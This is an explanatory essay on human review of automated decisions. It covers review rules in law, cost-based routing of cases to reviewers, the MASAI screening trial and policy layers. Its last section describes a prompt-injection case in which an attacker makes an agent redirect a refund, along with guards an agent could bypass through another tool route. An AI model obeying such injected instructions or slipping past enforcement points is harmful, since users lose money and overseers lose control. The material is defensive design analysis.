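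Suppose a bank's software freezes 1,000 accounts a day for suspected fraud, and staff review 100 of those cases before the freeze. The other 900 freezes are solely automated. The bank may be allowed to make them, but it owes those 900 customers the legal safeguards. The guidance therefore does not require the bank to hire more reviewers, but it prevents the bank from claiming that staff reviewed all 1,000 cases.

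None of the five criteria mentions time. A reviewer can hardly take the relevant data into account without opening the file, so the 1.2-second denials that former Cigna employees described would surely fail the criteria. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a long file is harder to judge, and the ICO gives no minimum review time.

The guidance is also still a draft. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says the final version is expected later in 2026, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which suggests they need the guidance.

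### Oversight built into the product

The GDPR and its British successor cover decisions about individuals, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a system is being designed. Companies that build "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. But the credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud, and ordinary social media moderation is not on the list, so many payment blocks and post removals fall outside Article 14.

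The design must enable the overseer to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It must also help her stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Laws rarely address the reviewer's state of mind. Awareness is probably a weak remedy, though, since urging people to pay attention did not help in Mackworth's experiments. A company might also argue that an on-screen warning makes reviewers sufficiently aware of the problem, and Article 14 does not require the company to test whether they still catch errors.

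Under the rule for remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification stops one person from copying the other's answer, but the second check adds little if the same poor photographs mislead both people.

EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from this rule on the ground that a second verification would be disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest, so the exemption may remove the second verifier where a mistake would do the most harm.

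None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

For the woman who quoted an insult, the relevant rule is Article 20 of the DSA, which already applies and bars the platform from deciding her complaint by automated means alone. Unlike the ICO's guidance, it doesn't list what the supervising staff must read, understand or be able to change. It also covers only the complaint, so the platform can remove her post first and involve staff afterwards, which would fail the ICO's test for the original decision.

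### California's two laws

In California, companies can avoid some duties if a person takes part in the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted rules on automated decision-making technology on 24 July 2025, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). The California Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

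The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. According to Kegler Brown, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions are close to the ICO's, and neither set includes a condition about time.

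A business that meets these conditions is exempt from the rules on automated decisions under what National Law Review calls the "human involvement" exception. Other businesses must notify people before using the technology, explain their decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. For example, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* notes that this reviewer must also understand the output and have the authority to change the decision.

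This gives companies a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. If a company's reviewers approve everything without thinking and nobody finds out, the people affected lose the notice and explanation they would have received if the company had acknowledged that its decisions were automated. The agency also dropped a proposal that would have required businesses' risk assessments to evaluate the need for human involvement, so the assessments may not reveal the problem.

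California's second law, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers employment. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. An employee dismissed in this way must receive a written notice that a human reviewed the decision, with contact details for someone who can answer questions about it.

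The reviewer can corroborate the output with personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work. She can also use the same data that the system used, which is a weakness. If a faulty clock recorded an employee as late six times, a reviewer who checks the clock's records will find six late arrivals. Robodebt's averages would likewise have matched the tax data the government used to calculate them. The reviewer needs independent evidence to find this sort of error, and the law allows her to look for it but doesn't require it.

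The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, so courts may face much the same question as with "draws strongly". Once someone has shown that the employer used a system for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system. But the rest of the law refers to "disciplinary or termination" decisions, so an employer might argue that the burden of proof does not shift when it dismisses somebody. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from earlier drafts, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

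The law probably would not protect Uber's drivers in California, because it covers only employees and the state generally treats the drivers as independent contractors. In 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill that would have included contractors and covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

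The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour and the reviewer costs $40, an employer that faced only this penalty would save money on average by skipping reviews whenever its chance of paying was below 8 percent. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier. But legislators removed a provision that would have let workers themselves sue for damages under the law, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

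### What the laws demand and what they measure

None of these laws sets a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or an expected reversal rate.

| Law | What the person must be able to do | Related number | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Have a real influence on the decision | None | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the draft guidance | Weigh the data, understand the system and change the decision before it applies | None | Usually lawful with safeguards |
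| AI Act, Article 14 | Interpret, override and stop the system | Two verifiers for remote biometric identification | A breach, once the duties apply |
| DSA, Article 20 | Supervise decisions on complaints | None, but platforms report times and reversals | A breach |
| California privacy rules | Interpret the output, analyse it and change the decision | None | Notice, explanation and opt-out duties apply |
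| SB 947 | Corroborate the output | None | Employer may not use the output |

The DSA comes closest to measuring human review. It requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and the median time they took to decide. Very large platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each EU language and those moderators' qualifications. An outsider can see, for example, that a platform has few Portuguese-speaking moderators and ask how they handle its Portuguese complaints, but no rule sets a minimum number.

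The median time measures how long users wait for an answer, not how long a reviewer spends on each complaint. A reviewer at a platform that answers in two days may spend ten minutes on a complaint or five seconds. The GDPR similarly limits the wait, normally giving an organisation one month to respond when a person exercises her rights. These rules protect people from delay, but they also give a short-staffed operation a reason to review faster, and no rule encourages it to spend longer on each case.

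### Whether to set a number

A legal limit on how many cases a reviewer may decide each day would be much easier to enforce. Without one, a regulator has to reconstruct what a reviewer knew and did, mostly from records that the company holds. If the limit had been 120 cases a day (six hours at 3 minutes each), anyone with Cigna's records could have seen at once that one medical director was exceeding it by rejecting about 3,000 a day. A limit would also let reviewers refuse a larger queue without arguing with a manager about what counts as careful review.

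Some regulators already set limits of this kind. Under section 493.1274 of the Code of Federal Regulations, people who screen cervical smears for cancer in American laboratories may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and must take at least eight hours to examine that many. At that maximum rate, they spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each slide. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum rather than a performance target, and the laboratory must also set a limit for each person based on their performance and reassess it every six months.

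The main objection to a minimum review time is that decisions vary far more than cervical test slides do. A reviewer might need 20 seconds for an obvious spam post and two hours for a disputed dismissal, so a single minimum would be far too long for the post and far too short for the dismissal. Reviewers can also leave a case open until the minimum time has passed. Forcing people to slow down did not help in Wolfe's experiments, and people who read cervical tests miss abnormalities more often when they are rare, despite the cap on their workload.

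A required reversal rate would be worse, because the right rate depends on how often the software errs. Suppose the law required reviewers to reverse at least 5 percent of decisions. If software made 10,000 decisions and 100 were wrong, reviewers would have to reverse at least 400 correct ones. The detector in the running example flags 19,425 posts a day, 14,925 of them wrongly. Its reviewers could meet the target by clearing about 970 of the wrongly flagged posts and leaving almost 14,000 other harmless posts flagged. The reversal rate is useful to know, but interpreting it requires an estimate of the software's error rate.

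Companies might also respond to a caseload limit by reviewing fewer cases. In the UK and under California's privacy rules, a company can usually drop human review if it accepts the duties that come with full automation. That is not necessarily bad for the person affected, because she then learns that software decided her case and can challenge the decision. A two-second review may leave her with neither right. Employers would not have this option under SB 947, so to meet a limit they would have to spend more on review or rely less on the software.

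The case for numerical limits on caseloads is therefore strongest within one kind of work, where a regulator can find out how long careful people take. A regulator could presume that anyone who works far faster is not reviewing the cases, and leave the company to prove otherwise, as the Amsterdam court in effect did with Uber. This would make it much harder to pass off the quickest approvals as human review, though it would not show that slower reviewers do the job well.

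## Choosing which cases go to a person

None of these laws specifies which cases a company's reviewers should see when they can't see them all. In the running example, reviewers get the posts the detector flags. This wastes some of their time, because a few flagged posts are so plainly harmful that a reviewer adds nothing. It also leaves out doubtful posts that were almost flagged. A better rule weighs the time a review takes against the harm it is likely to prevent.

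### A rule from three costs

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Machine-learning researchers call this the reject option, and the rejected cases can go to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the large literature that followed.

In the simplest version, every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c. The classifier should then decline whenever the probability of harm is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier answers if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 and declines in between. The classifier gives the same answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

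On a platform, the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to unequal costs, which requires two separate thresholds. They are easy to derive. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful post, B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one, and r the cost of a review. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the platform's three options have these expected costs:

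| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the post up | pM |
| Remove it | (1 − p)B |
| Send it to a reviewer | r |

A review is the cheapest option when r is less than both pM and (1 − p)B, which means:

r/M < p < 1 − r/B

Suppose a review costs $2, as in the earlier example, a harmful post left up does $100 of damage, and a wrongful removal does $20. The platform should then send a post to a reviewer if its probability of harm is between 0.02 and 0.90. At 0.50, leaving the post up costs $50 on average and removing it costs $10, so a $2 review is worthwhile. At 0.95, removing the post costs only $1 on average, so a review would cost more than it could save.

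If reviews cost more, the band narrows from both ends. At about $16.70 per review, it closes at a probability of one in six, the same point at which a platform with no reviewers should switch from leaving posts up to removing them.

A manager can also use the rule to work out the costs that existing thresholds imply. The platform in the first section removed posts that scored above 0.95 and sent those between 0.80 and 0.95 to a reviewer. If the scores are probabilities and a perfect review costs $2, those thresholds imply that a missed post costs $2.50 and a wrongful removal costs $40. If the manager finds those figures absurd, the thresholds should change.

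### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose that the reviewer misses 20 percent of harmful posts and wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless ones. Sending a post to her costs $2 for her time plus the expected cost of her mistakes:

2 + 0.20 × 100p + 0.05 × 20(1 − p) = 3 + 19p

This is less than the cost of leaving the post up, 100p, when p is above 0.037, and less than the cost of removing it, 20(1 − p), when p is below 0.436. The band has shrunk from 0.02–0.90 to about 0.04–0.44.

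Almost all of the change is at the top of the band, where the software would otherwise remove the post, so every harmful post the reviewer clears is a new mistake that costs $100. At a probability of 0.60, automatic removal costs $8 on average and a review costs $14.40, of which $12 comes from harmful posts that she clears. Her wrongful removals hardly matter, and if they were her only mistakes, the upper limit would be 0.89. At the bottom of the band, the software would leave the post up, so a reviewer who catches four harmful posts in five improves on that. Even if harm is so rare there that she misses half of it, the lower limit rises only to about 0.06.

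If a reviewer makes enough errors, no band of cases is worth sending to her. With these costs, that happens when her two error rates add up to 88 percent. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands, so if they had also refused 2 percent of the safe ones, asking them about any command would not have been worthwhile at the same costs.

### The price of a full queue

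The rule so far treats each post in isolation. When the queue is full, reviewing one post delays or prevents the review of another. The platform can account for this by adding a penalty to the rule for each post sent to review, and raising the penalty until the band contains only as many posts as reviewers can handle.

| Extra price per review | Band with a perfect reviewer | Band with the reviewer who makes mistakes |
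|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.02 to 0.90 | 0.04 to 0.44 |
| $3 | 0.05 to 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| $8 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.23 |

The posts that stay in the band are those where a review saves the most. With the reviewer who makes mistakes, no posts remain in the band once the extra price reaches $10.50, and the software should then decide every post until the queue shortens.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose an algorithm that uses the number of similar posts already waiting for review to estimate how much delay another would cause. It sends a post to reviewers only if the expected loss from deciding without them outweighs that delay. They argue that the fixed thresholds platforms typically use overload the queue when many borderline posts arrive at once, and keep posts from reviewers who have time for them when few arrive.

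Lykouris and Weng also prove bounds on how far each policy falls short of the best that limited staff could achieve. If the software alone or the reviewers alone decide everything, the shortfall grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay in view. With their algorithm, it grows no faster than the square root of that time, so if posts stay in view four times as long, the shortfall at most about doubles. The proofs assume that reviewers always find the right answer, and the tests are simulations, so the gain on a real platform could be much smaller.

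When the price moves, two people who post the same words a week apart can get different treatment. A harmless post with a score of 0.40 goes to a reviewer on a quiet day, but the software removes it when the extra price reaches $3. Neither person would know why unless the platform records the price along with the decision.

### When the score is not a probability

All these thresholds depend on the score being a probability. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often posts are harmful, so that 80 percent of the posts scored 0.8 are harmful. A detector can rank posts perfectly, with every harmful post above every harmless one, and still be badly calibrated. Ranking is enough to choose the 1,000 most suspicious posts, but applying the cost rule also requires the probability that each post is harmful.

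Calibration often fails. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks, which most modern detectors use. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier research in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. Small errors matter less because a wrong score changes the decision only if it moves the post across a threshold.

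A detector can also lose its calibration when a platform uses it where harmful posts are rarer. Suppose engineers calibrate it on traffic in which 5 percent of posts are harmful, and the platform then uses it where only 0.5 percent are. If harmful and harmless posts otherwise look the same in both places, a post that scores 0.80 has only a 28 percent chance of being harmful. The software would remove the post automatically because 0.80 is above the 0.04–0.44 review band, but 28 percent is within the band, so the post should go to a reviewer.

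Engineers usually correct the scores by having people label a sample of posts and measuring how often the detector is right at each score. The sample must come from the traffic the detector will screen, and engineers need to repeat the process as that traffic changes.

### Sending cases where people do better

Even a well-calibrated score measures only how unsure the model is, not whether a person would do better. Learning-to-defer methods train the router, the part of the system that chooses who decides, to account for both. They use cases that the model and reviewers have each judged, along with the right answers, so that the router can learn which kinds of case benefit from a reviewer.

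Suppose each post in two groups has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. Reviewers know the language of the first group well, so they miss 5 percent of its harmful posts and wrongly remove 2 percent of its harmless ones. The second group is in a dialect few of them understand, so they miss 60 percent and wrongly remove 30 percent. With the same costs as before, a review costs $3.78 on average in the familiar language and $24.20 in the dialect, while automatic removal costs $14 in both groups. A router that used only the score would treat the groups alike, but one that had learned to defer would send the familiar posts to reviewers and remove the dialect posts automatically.

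That is the cheapest choice with the current staff, but it's bad for people who write in the dialect, since 70 percent of the removed posts are harmless. The platform should hire someone who understands the dialect. A router can't correct for this gap in staffing, because it is built around the existing reviewers. It also needs retraining when the reviewers change, and it inherits any mistakes in the answers it was trained on.

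The size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. Lykouris and Weng point out that a case where the software is fairly sure can deserve a review more than a borderline one. Suppose a comment is as likely to be rude as not, and either mistake costs $1. Deciding without a reviewer loses 50 cents on average, so a $2 review isn't worth paying for. Suppose instead that a post has a 5 percent chance of revealing a home address, which would do $100 of harm, while a wrongful removal costs $10. Leaving it up loses $5 on average and removing it loses $9.50, so a $2 review is worth paying for even though the post is probably harmless.

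### Disagreement and costly mistakes

Platforms often say they send "uncertain" cases to people. "Uncertain" can mean that people disagree about a post or that the software is likely to make a serious mistake on it. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested whether the two meanings apply to the same posts.

He used 142,658 online comments from a public collection that records what share of human raters called each comment toxic. A commercial model, which he does not name, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment and gave a probability for every answer. The model costs $0.000025 per comment, so it could screen the million posts in the running example for $25 a day.

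Yadav compared two signals for choosing which comments to escalate. One was the model's confidence, meaning how far its main answer was from 0.5. The other, which he calls decomposition-spread, measured how uncertain the model's answers were on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity.

The narrower questions scored 0.75 at finding disputed comments, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model's confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The model gave one sarcastic comment, "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", a 0.96 probability of being toxic, but only 59 percent of raters called it toxic.

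The result reversed when the aim was to reduce the cost of mistakes. Yadav set the cost of a miss at 5, a wrongful removal at 1 and a review at 0.5. He then measured the cost averaged over different amounts of escalation, so lower is better:

| How the system chose comments to escalate | Average cost |
|---|---|
| With perfect knowledge | 0.417 |
| By the model's own confidence | 0.504 |
| By the spread of the narrower questions | 0.542 |
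| At random | 0.546 |

The cost rule explains why disagreement was a poor guide. With Yadav's costs, the band for a perfect reviewer runs from a 0.10 to a 0.50 probability of harm. He treats the share of raters who called a comment toxic as that probability, so a comment that splits them evenly is at the top of the band, where a review saves nothing. Review saves the most when one in six raters calls a comment toxic, because most people agree that the comment is fine but a mistake would have a high cost.

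The model's confidence worked better largely by accident. The model was badly calibrated. When it gave a probability of 0.97, only 49 percent of raters on average called the comment toxic. Recalibration reduced the average gap between its probabilities and the raters' views from 0.33 to 0.13 on ordinary traffic. A raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a true value of about 0.24, so the comments on which the model seemed least sure were close to one in six, the point where reviews save most. When Yadav corrected the scores and escalated the comments closest to a true 0.5, the cost rose to 0.554, worse than choosing at random.

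He recommends that a platform with calibrated scores escalate the posts where an automatic decision has the highest expected cost, which is another form of the cost rule. For contested posts such as satire and reclaimed slurs, he recommends a separate signal, checked against real disagreement. A platform that wants both kinds of post reviewed would need two ways of selecting posts for review.

The separation between the two aims seems sound, since it follows from the costs and held in most of the cost combinations Yadav tried. The specific signals are less dependable. Choosing cases by confidence captured only about a third of the possible saving over random choice. The narrower questions lost their advantage on 7,599 comments from another platform, where the subject was hate speech rather than toxicity. They also did not help specialist toxicity models, whose confidence already tracked disagreement.

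The study also assumes that a human decision resolves the case. When raters split 59 to 41 on a comment, the decision depends heavily on which person reviews it, so sending it to a single reviewer replaces the software's result with one person's opinion. Using several reviewers or writing a clearer rule would help more with these comments.

### One radiologist or two

The best field test of routing by score is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. European breast cancer screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although radiologists are scarce. MASAI used software to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

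Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after their own reading.

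*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the first results for the whole trial. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one.

| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
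| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, the radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers than with double reading, with almost the same number of false alarms. Screening with AI support found 338 of the 420 cancers diagnosed (80.5 percent), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8 percent) for double reading.

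Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance that the rate with AI support could be at most 20 percent higher than with double reading. It was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). AI support therefore stayed within that limit, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers.

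Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have done harm. The trial found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring because these are the most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

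The trial also cannot separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of the other help the radiologists had. Knowing the score may have improved their work. The researchers wanted the radiologists to know which examinations were more likely to contain cancer, so that they would miss fewer cancers in those and raise fewer false alarms in the rest. This is a sensible response to the problem of rare targets, but it could also have made the radiologists defer to the software. They do not seem to have deferred much, since they recalled only 39 percent of the women whose examinations were in the highest-risk group, although they had instructions to recall all of them except where the finding was an obvious false alarm.

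A radiologist read every examination in the trial, so it supports using a score to decide which ones need a second person, but it did not test leaving cases to software alone. The score was a ranking rather than a probability. The software's makers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, which let the hospitals predict the workload, though 7.2 percent actually scored 10. Screening programmes with other software, other machines or less experienced radiologists may get different results.

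### Reusing decisions that people have already made

A platform can also reduce the number of reviews by applying an earlier decision to a new case. In *Options, Not Clicks*, most participants did this with their coding agents by choosing "Always Allow", which approves later actions that may differ from the first. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and lets the system reuse an approval only if the same policy version applies, the new case matches the old one on a list of recorded details, and the original reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. The system must also write a new record that links to the human decision.

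Researchers replayed public records of 271,035 human decisions to see how many reviews an automated system could have skipped and how often its decisions would have differed from the human ones. The records covered code changes by AI agents, machine translations of Wikipedia articles and suggestions from an AI writing assistant. For code and translations, the researchers also tested fixed rules for skipping certain reviews. The code rule, for example, skips review of changes that affect only documentation and pass automatic checks.

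| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews avoided by reuse alone | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, as a share of all cases | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews avoided by reuse and fixed rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, as a share of all cases | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |

The disagreement figures look small partly because they include all the cases that people still reviewed. In the cases where the system skipped human review, it disagreed with people on about 1 percent of code changes, 42 percent of translations and 38 percent of writing suggestions.

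Reusing a reviewer's past decision fails when the list of details that must match leaves out something that mattered to the reviewer. For writing suggestions, the list covered the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion itself, so the system could apply a writer's verdict on one suggestion to a different one. A longer list prevents this but produces fewer matches. For code, a match required the same repository, changes and test results, and reuse saved almost nothing.

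The fixed rule for translations did worst. It skipped human review for short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed checks on vocabulary and structure. This avoided another 8.2 percent of reviews, but the system disagreed with people in about 63 percent of those cases. Some of the passages read awkwardly despite passing every check, so people had smoothed the wording or moved phrases around.

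A disagreement is not always an error, since two good translators may word a sentence differently. Whether to skip review therefore depends on the average cost of a disagreement. If a review costs $2, skipping it saves money when that average is below about $200 for these code changes, or about $3 for the extra translations.

These figures come from a replay rather than a live system. The public records do not include reviewers' credentials, so Bindschaedler and colleagues could not apply that condition to real approvals. Fewer reviews might therefore qualify for reuse in practice. Reuse can also repeat one person's mistake many times, as happened with the #AlAqsa hashtag. Limiting the number of reuses, or requiring a fresh review after a set period, would reduce the damage.

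### Errors the software is sure of

Rules based on scores send reviewers the cases with middling scores, so reviewers are least likely to find mistakes where the score was close to 0 or 1. If a harmful post scores 0.01, the software leaves it up and no reviewer sees it. If a harmless post scores 0.99, the software removes it, and a reviewer sees it only if its author appeals.

A separate test for unfamiliar cases catches some of them. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model can't reliably tell the possible answers apart, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. A model can give an extreme score to a kind of post that was absent from its training data, such as a new form of fraud or a message designed to fool it. A novelty test measures how different a post is from the training data and can send it to a person whatever its score. But the test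 won't help the woman who quoted an insult if the training data contained many such posts with the wrong labels, because the model would then treat her post as neither novel nor ambiguous.

Random escalation covers these cases too. The platform sends a small random share of the posts outside the band to reviewers before it acts, so even someone who learns to write abuse that scores 0.01 can't be sure it will escape review. Reviewers should not know which posts were chosen at random, since they might take less care over posts they expect to be routine.

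This works best on automatic removals. Suppose the platform removes 3,000 posts a day automatically and first sends a random 5 percent to a reviewer. That is 150 posts, or seven and a half hours of work. If 97 percent of them are harmful, as their scores imply, a reviewer with the error rates above will clear about 33, mostly by mistake. If only half are harmful, she will clear about 86. Her mistakes make the result less precise, but the platform would still learn within a day that its scores were badly wrong.

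Among posts that the software leaves up, random escalation finds few harmful ones. Reviewing 1 percent of the 980,575 unflagged posts would take about 490 hours a day and include about five of the 500 harmful ones, leaving the other 495 up. The reviews help estimate how many harmful posts the detector misses, but a platform needs a better detector to stop those posts.

Random reviews also supply training data the platform would otherwise never get. Reviewers label only the posts that reach them, which Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling. If the detector wrongly classifies some kind of abuse as safe, no reviewer sees it and no label corrects the error, so the next version may learn the same mistake. Their algorithm therefore sends some posts to reviewers to get labels that would improve later decisions, and keeps at most one such post waiting at a time so that these reviews don't crowd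 out the rest. It chooses kinds of post for which it has too few labels to be sure of the right decision, so each review should teach it more than a review of a random post would. But it can choose well only if it estimates its own uncertainty correctly, which random selection doesn't require.

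## The policy layer: from a detector's score to a permitted action

Routing by score treats every post with the same score alike. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.91 to three posts that contain the same slur. In the first, a man uses it to threaten a neighbour and names the street where she lives. In the second, a newspaper quotes the threat in a report on his trial. In the third, the neighbour describes what he wrote to her. If the detector is meant to find hateful language, it has classified all three correctly, but the platform should not treat them the same way.

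Under the thresholds from the first section, all three posts go to a reviewer. If the platform lowered the removal threshold to 0.90, it would delete the newspaper's report and the neighbour's account along with the threat. If it raised the review threshold to 0.92, it would leave the threat up. To separate the posts, it has to use something other than the score:

| Post | What else the platform knows | Reasonable action |
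|---|---|---|
| Threat | It addresses a particular person and names her street | Remove it and suspend the account |
| News report | A known publisher put the slur in quotation marks | Leave it up behind a warning |
| Neighbour's account | The author quotes a message sent to her | Leave it up |

The choice also depends on how much harm a mistaken action does. A platform can accept weaker evidence for a warning than for a suspension, because an unnecessary warning adds a click for each reader, while a mistaken suspension locks the author out of her account.

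### One post through the layer

The policy layer takes the score, the evidence behind it, the context (such as who wrote the post and to whom) and the version of the policy in force. It returns one of four answers (allow, block, get more evidence, or escalate to a reviewer) and the rule that produced it. Here is an invented policy, version 14, for posts that score above 0.80 for hate speech. The layer applies the first rule that fits.

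1. If the post threatens a particular person, block it.
2. If a news publisher quotes the slur, allow the post with a warning.
3. If the slur is in quotation marks and the system has not loaded the conversation around it, load the conversation and start again.
4. If the author quotes the slur to report abuse, allow the post.
5. Otherwise, send the post to a reviewer.

Rules 1 and 2 do not apply to the neighbour's post. Rule 3 does, because the detector scored her post without the rest of the conversation. The system loads the conversation, finds the man's message above hers, and checks the rules again from the start. This time it reaches rule 4, leaves her post up, and records "allow, rule 4, version 14". If the man complains, the platform can tell him which rule it applied, which it could not do from the score of 0.91 alone.

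Most of the difficulty is in rule 4, because the evaluator has to judge whether the author is really reporting abuse. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether models can apply such distinctions. One criterion covered offensive wording but excluded words that were quoted, joking or incidental. On 20,000 online comments, four models caught 83 to 94 percent of those that met this criterion. But only 57 to 63 percent of their answers were right, so most of their mistakes were flagging comments they should have left alone.

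The models also often gave the same answer when judging a comment under two different criteria, one about the author's intent and one about practical instructions for causing harm, even when the correct answers differed. The correct answers came from formulas applied to another model's ratings, and people checked only some of those ratings. The models tested are also no longer the newest. Still, a platform that adds "except quotations" to its policy should check that its model's decisions change.

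### The point that decides and the point that enforces

Computer security has long separated deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013) defines a standard language for rules about who may use what. When a nurse asks for a patient's record, a policy enforcement point intercepts the request and passes it to a policy decision point. The decision point checks the request against the rules, such as a requirement that she work on the patient's ward, and returns an answer. The enforcement point then opens the record or refuses access.

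The answer can also include an obligation, such as writing to a log. A later OASIS draft defines an obligation as an operation the enforcement point should perform along with the decision. A hospital that works this way can change a rule in one place without rewriting every program that opens a record. On a social media platform, the policy layer is the decision point, and the software that removes posts is the enforcement point.

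Software agents need a different arrangement because an agent can misuse access that it legitimately has. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore moves the enforcement point from the resource to the tool call, which is the agent's request to use another program, for example to send an email or move money. Besides allowing or refusing a call, it adds a third option, human review, for actions that are lawful but consequential. It also has the system record every decision, including refusals.

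*MetaPermit* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a refund, and an attacker who gets the agent to use a different recipient. A rule about tools would allow the payment because the refund requires the transfer tool. But a later rule compares the call's details with the user's request and finds that the recipient does not match. The enforcement gate then blocks the transfer and sends the agent an instruction to continue only with calls that the original task requires.

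A language model that judged the whole request might also fall for the attacker's instructions. In *ActGov* (2026), the model only extracts certain facts, such as whether an account number came from the user or an untrusted email, and written conditions determine whether the call goes ahead. An attacker can still trick the model into reporting a false fact, but cannot make it waive the conditions.

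Enforcement also has to happen where the agent can't bypass it. In *AgentCap* (2026), the policy engine issues a token for each approved call, and a separate gateway checks the token before the call runs. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) puts enforcement between the agent and the data. The data's owner sets a limit on what any agent may do, and a second policy for each agent can only narrow that limit.

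*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares six places to put the enforcement point and finds a recurring tradeoff. A guard close to the model has access to more of the task, but an agent can bypass it by calling a tool through another route. A guard at a bank's server is much harder to bypass, but it may receive only the details of a $400 transfer and not the request that led to it. The paper recommends using several guards together.

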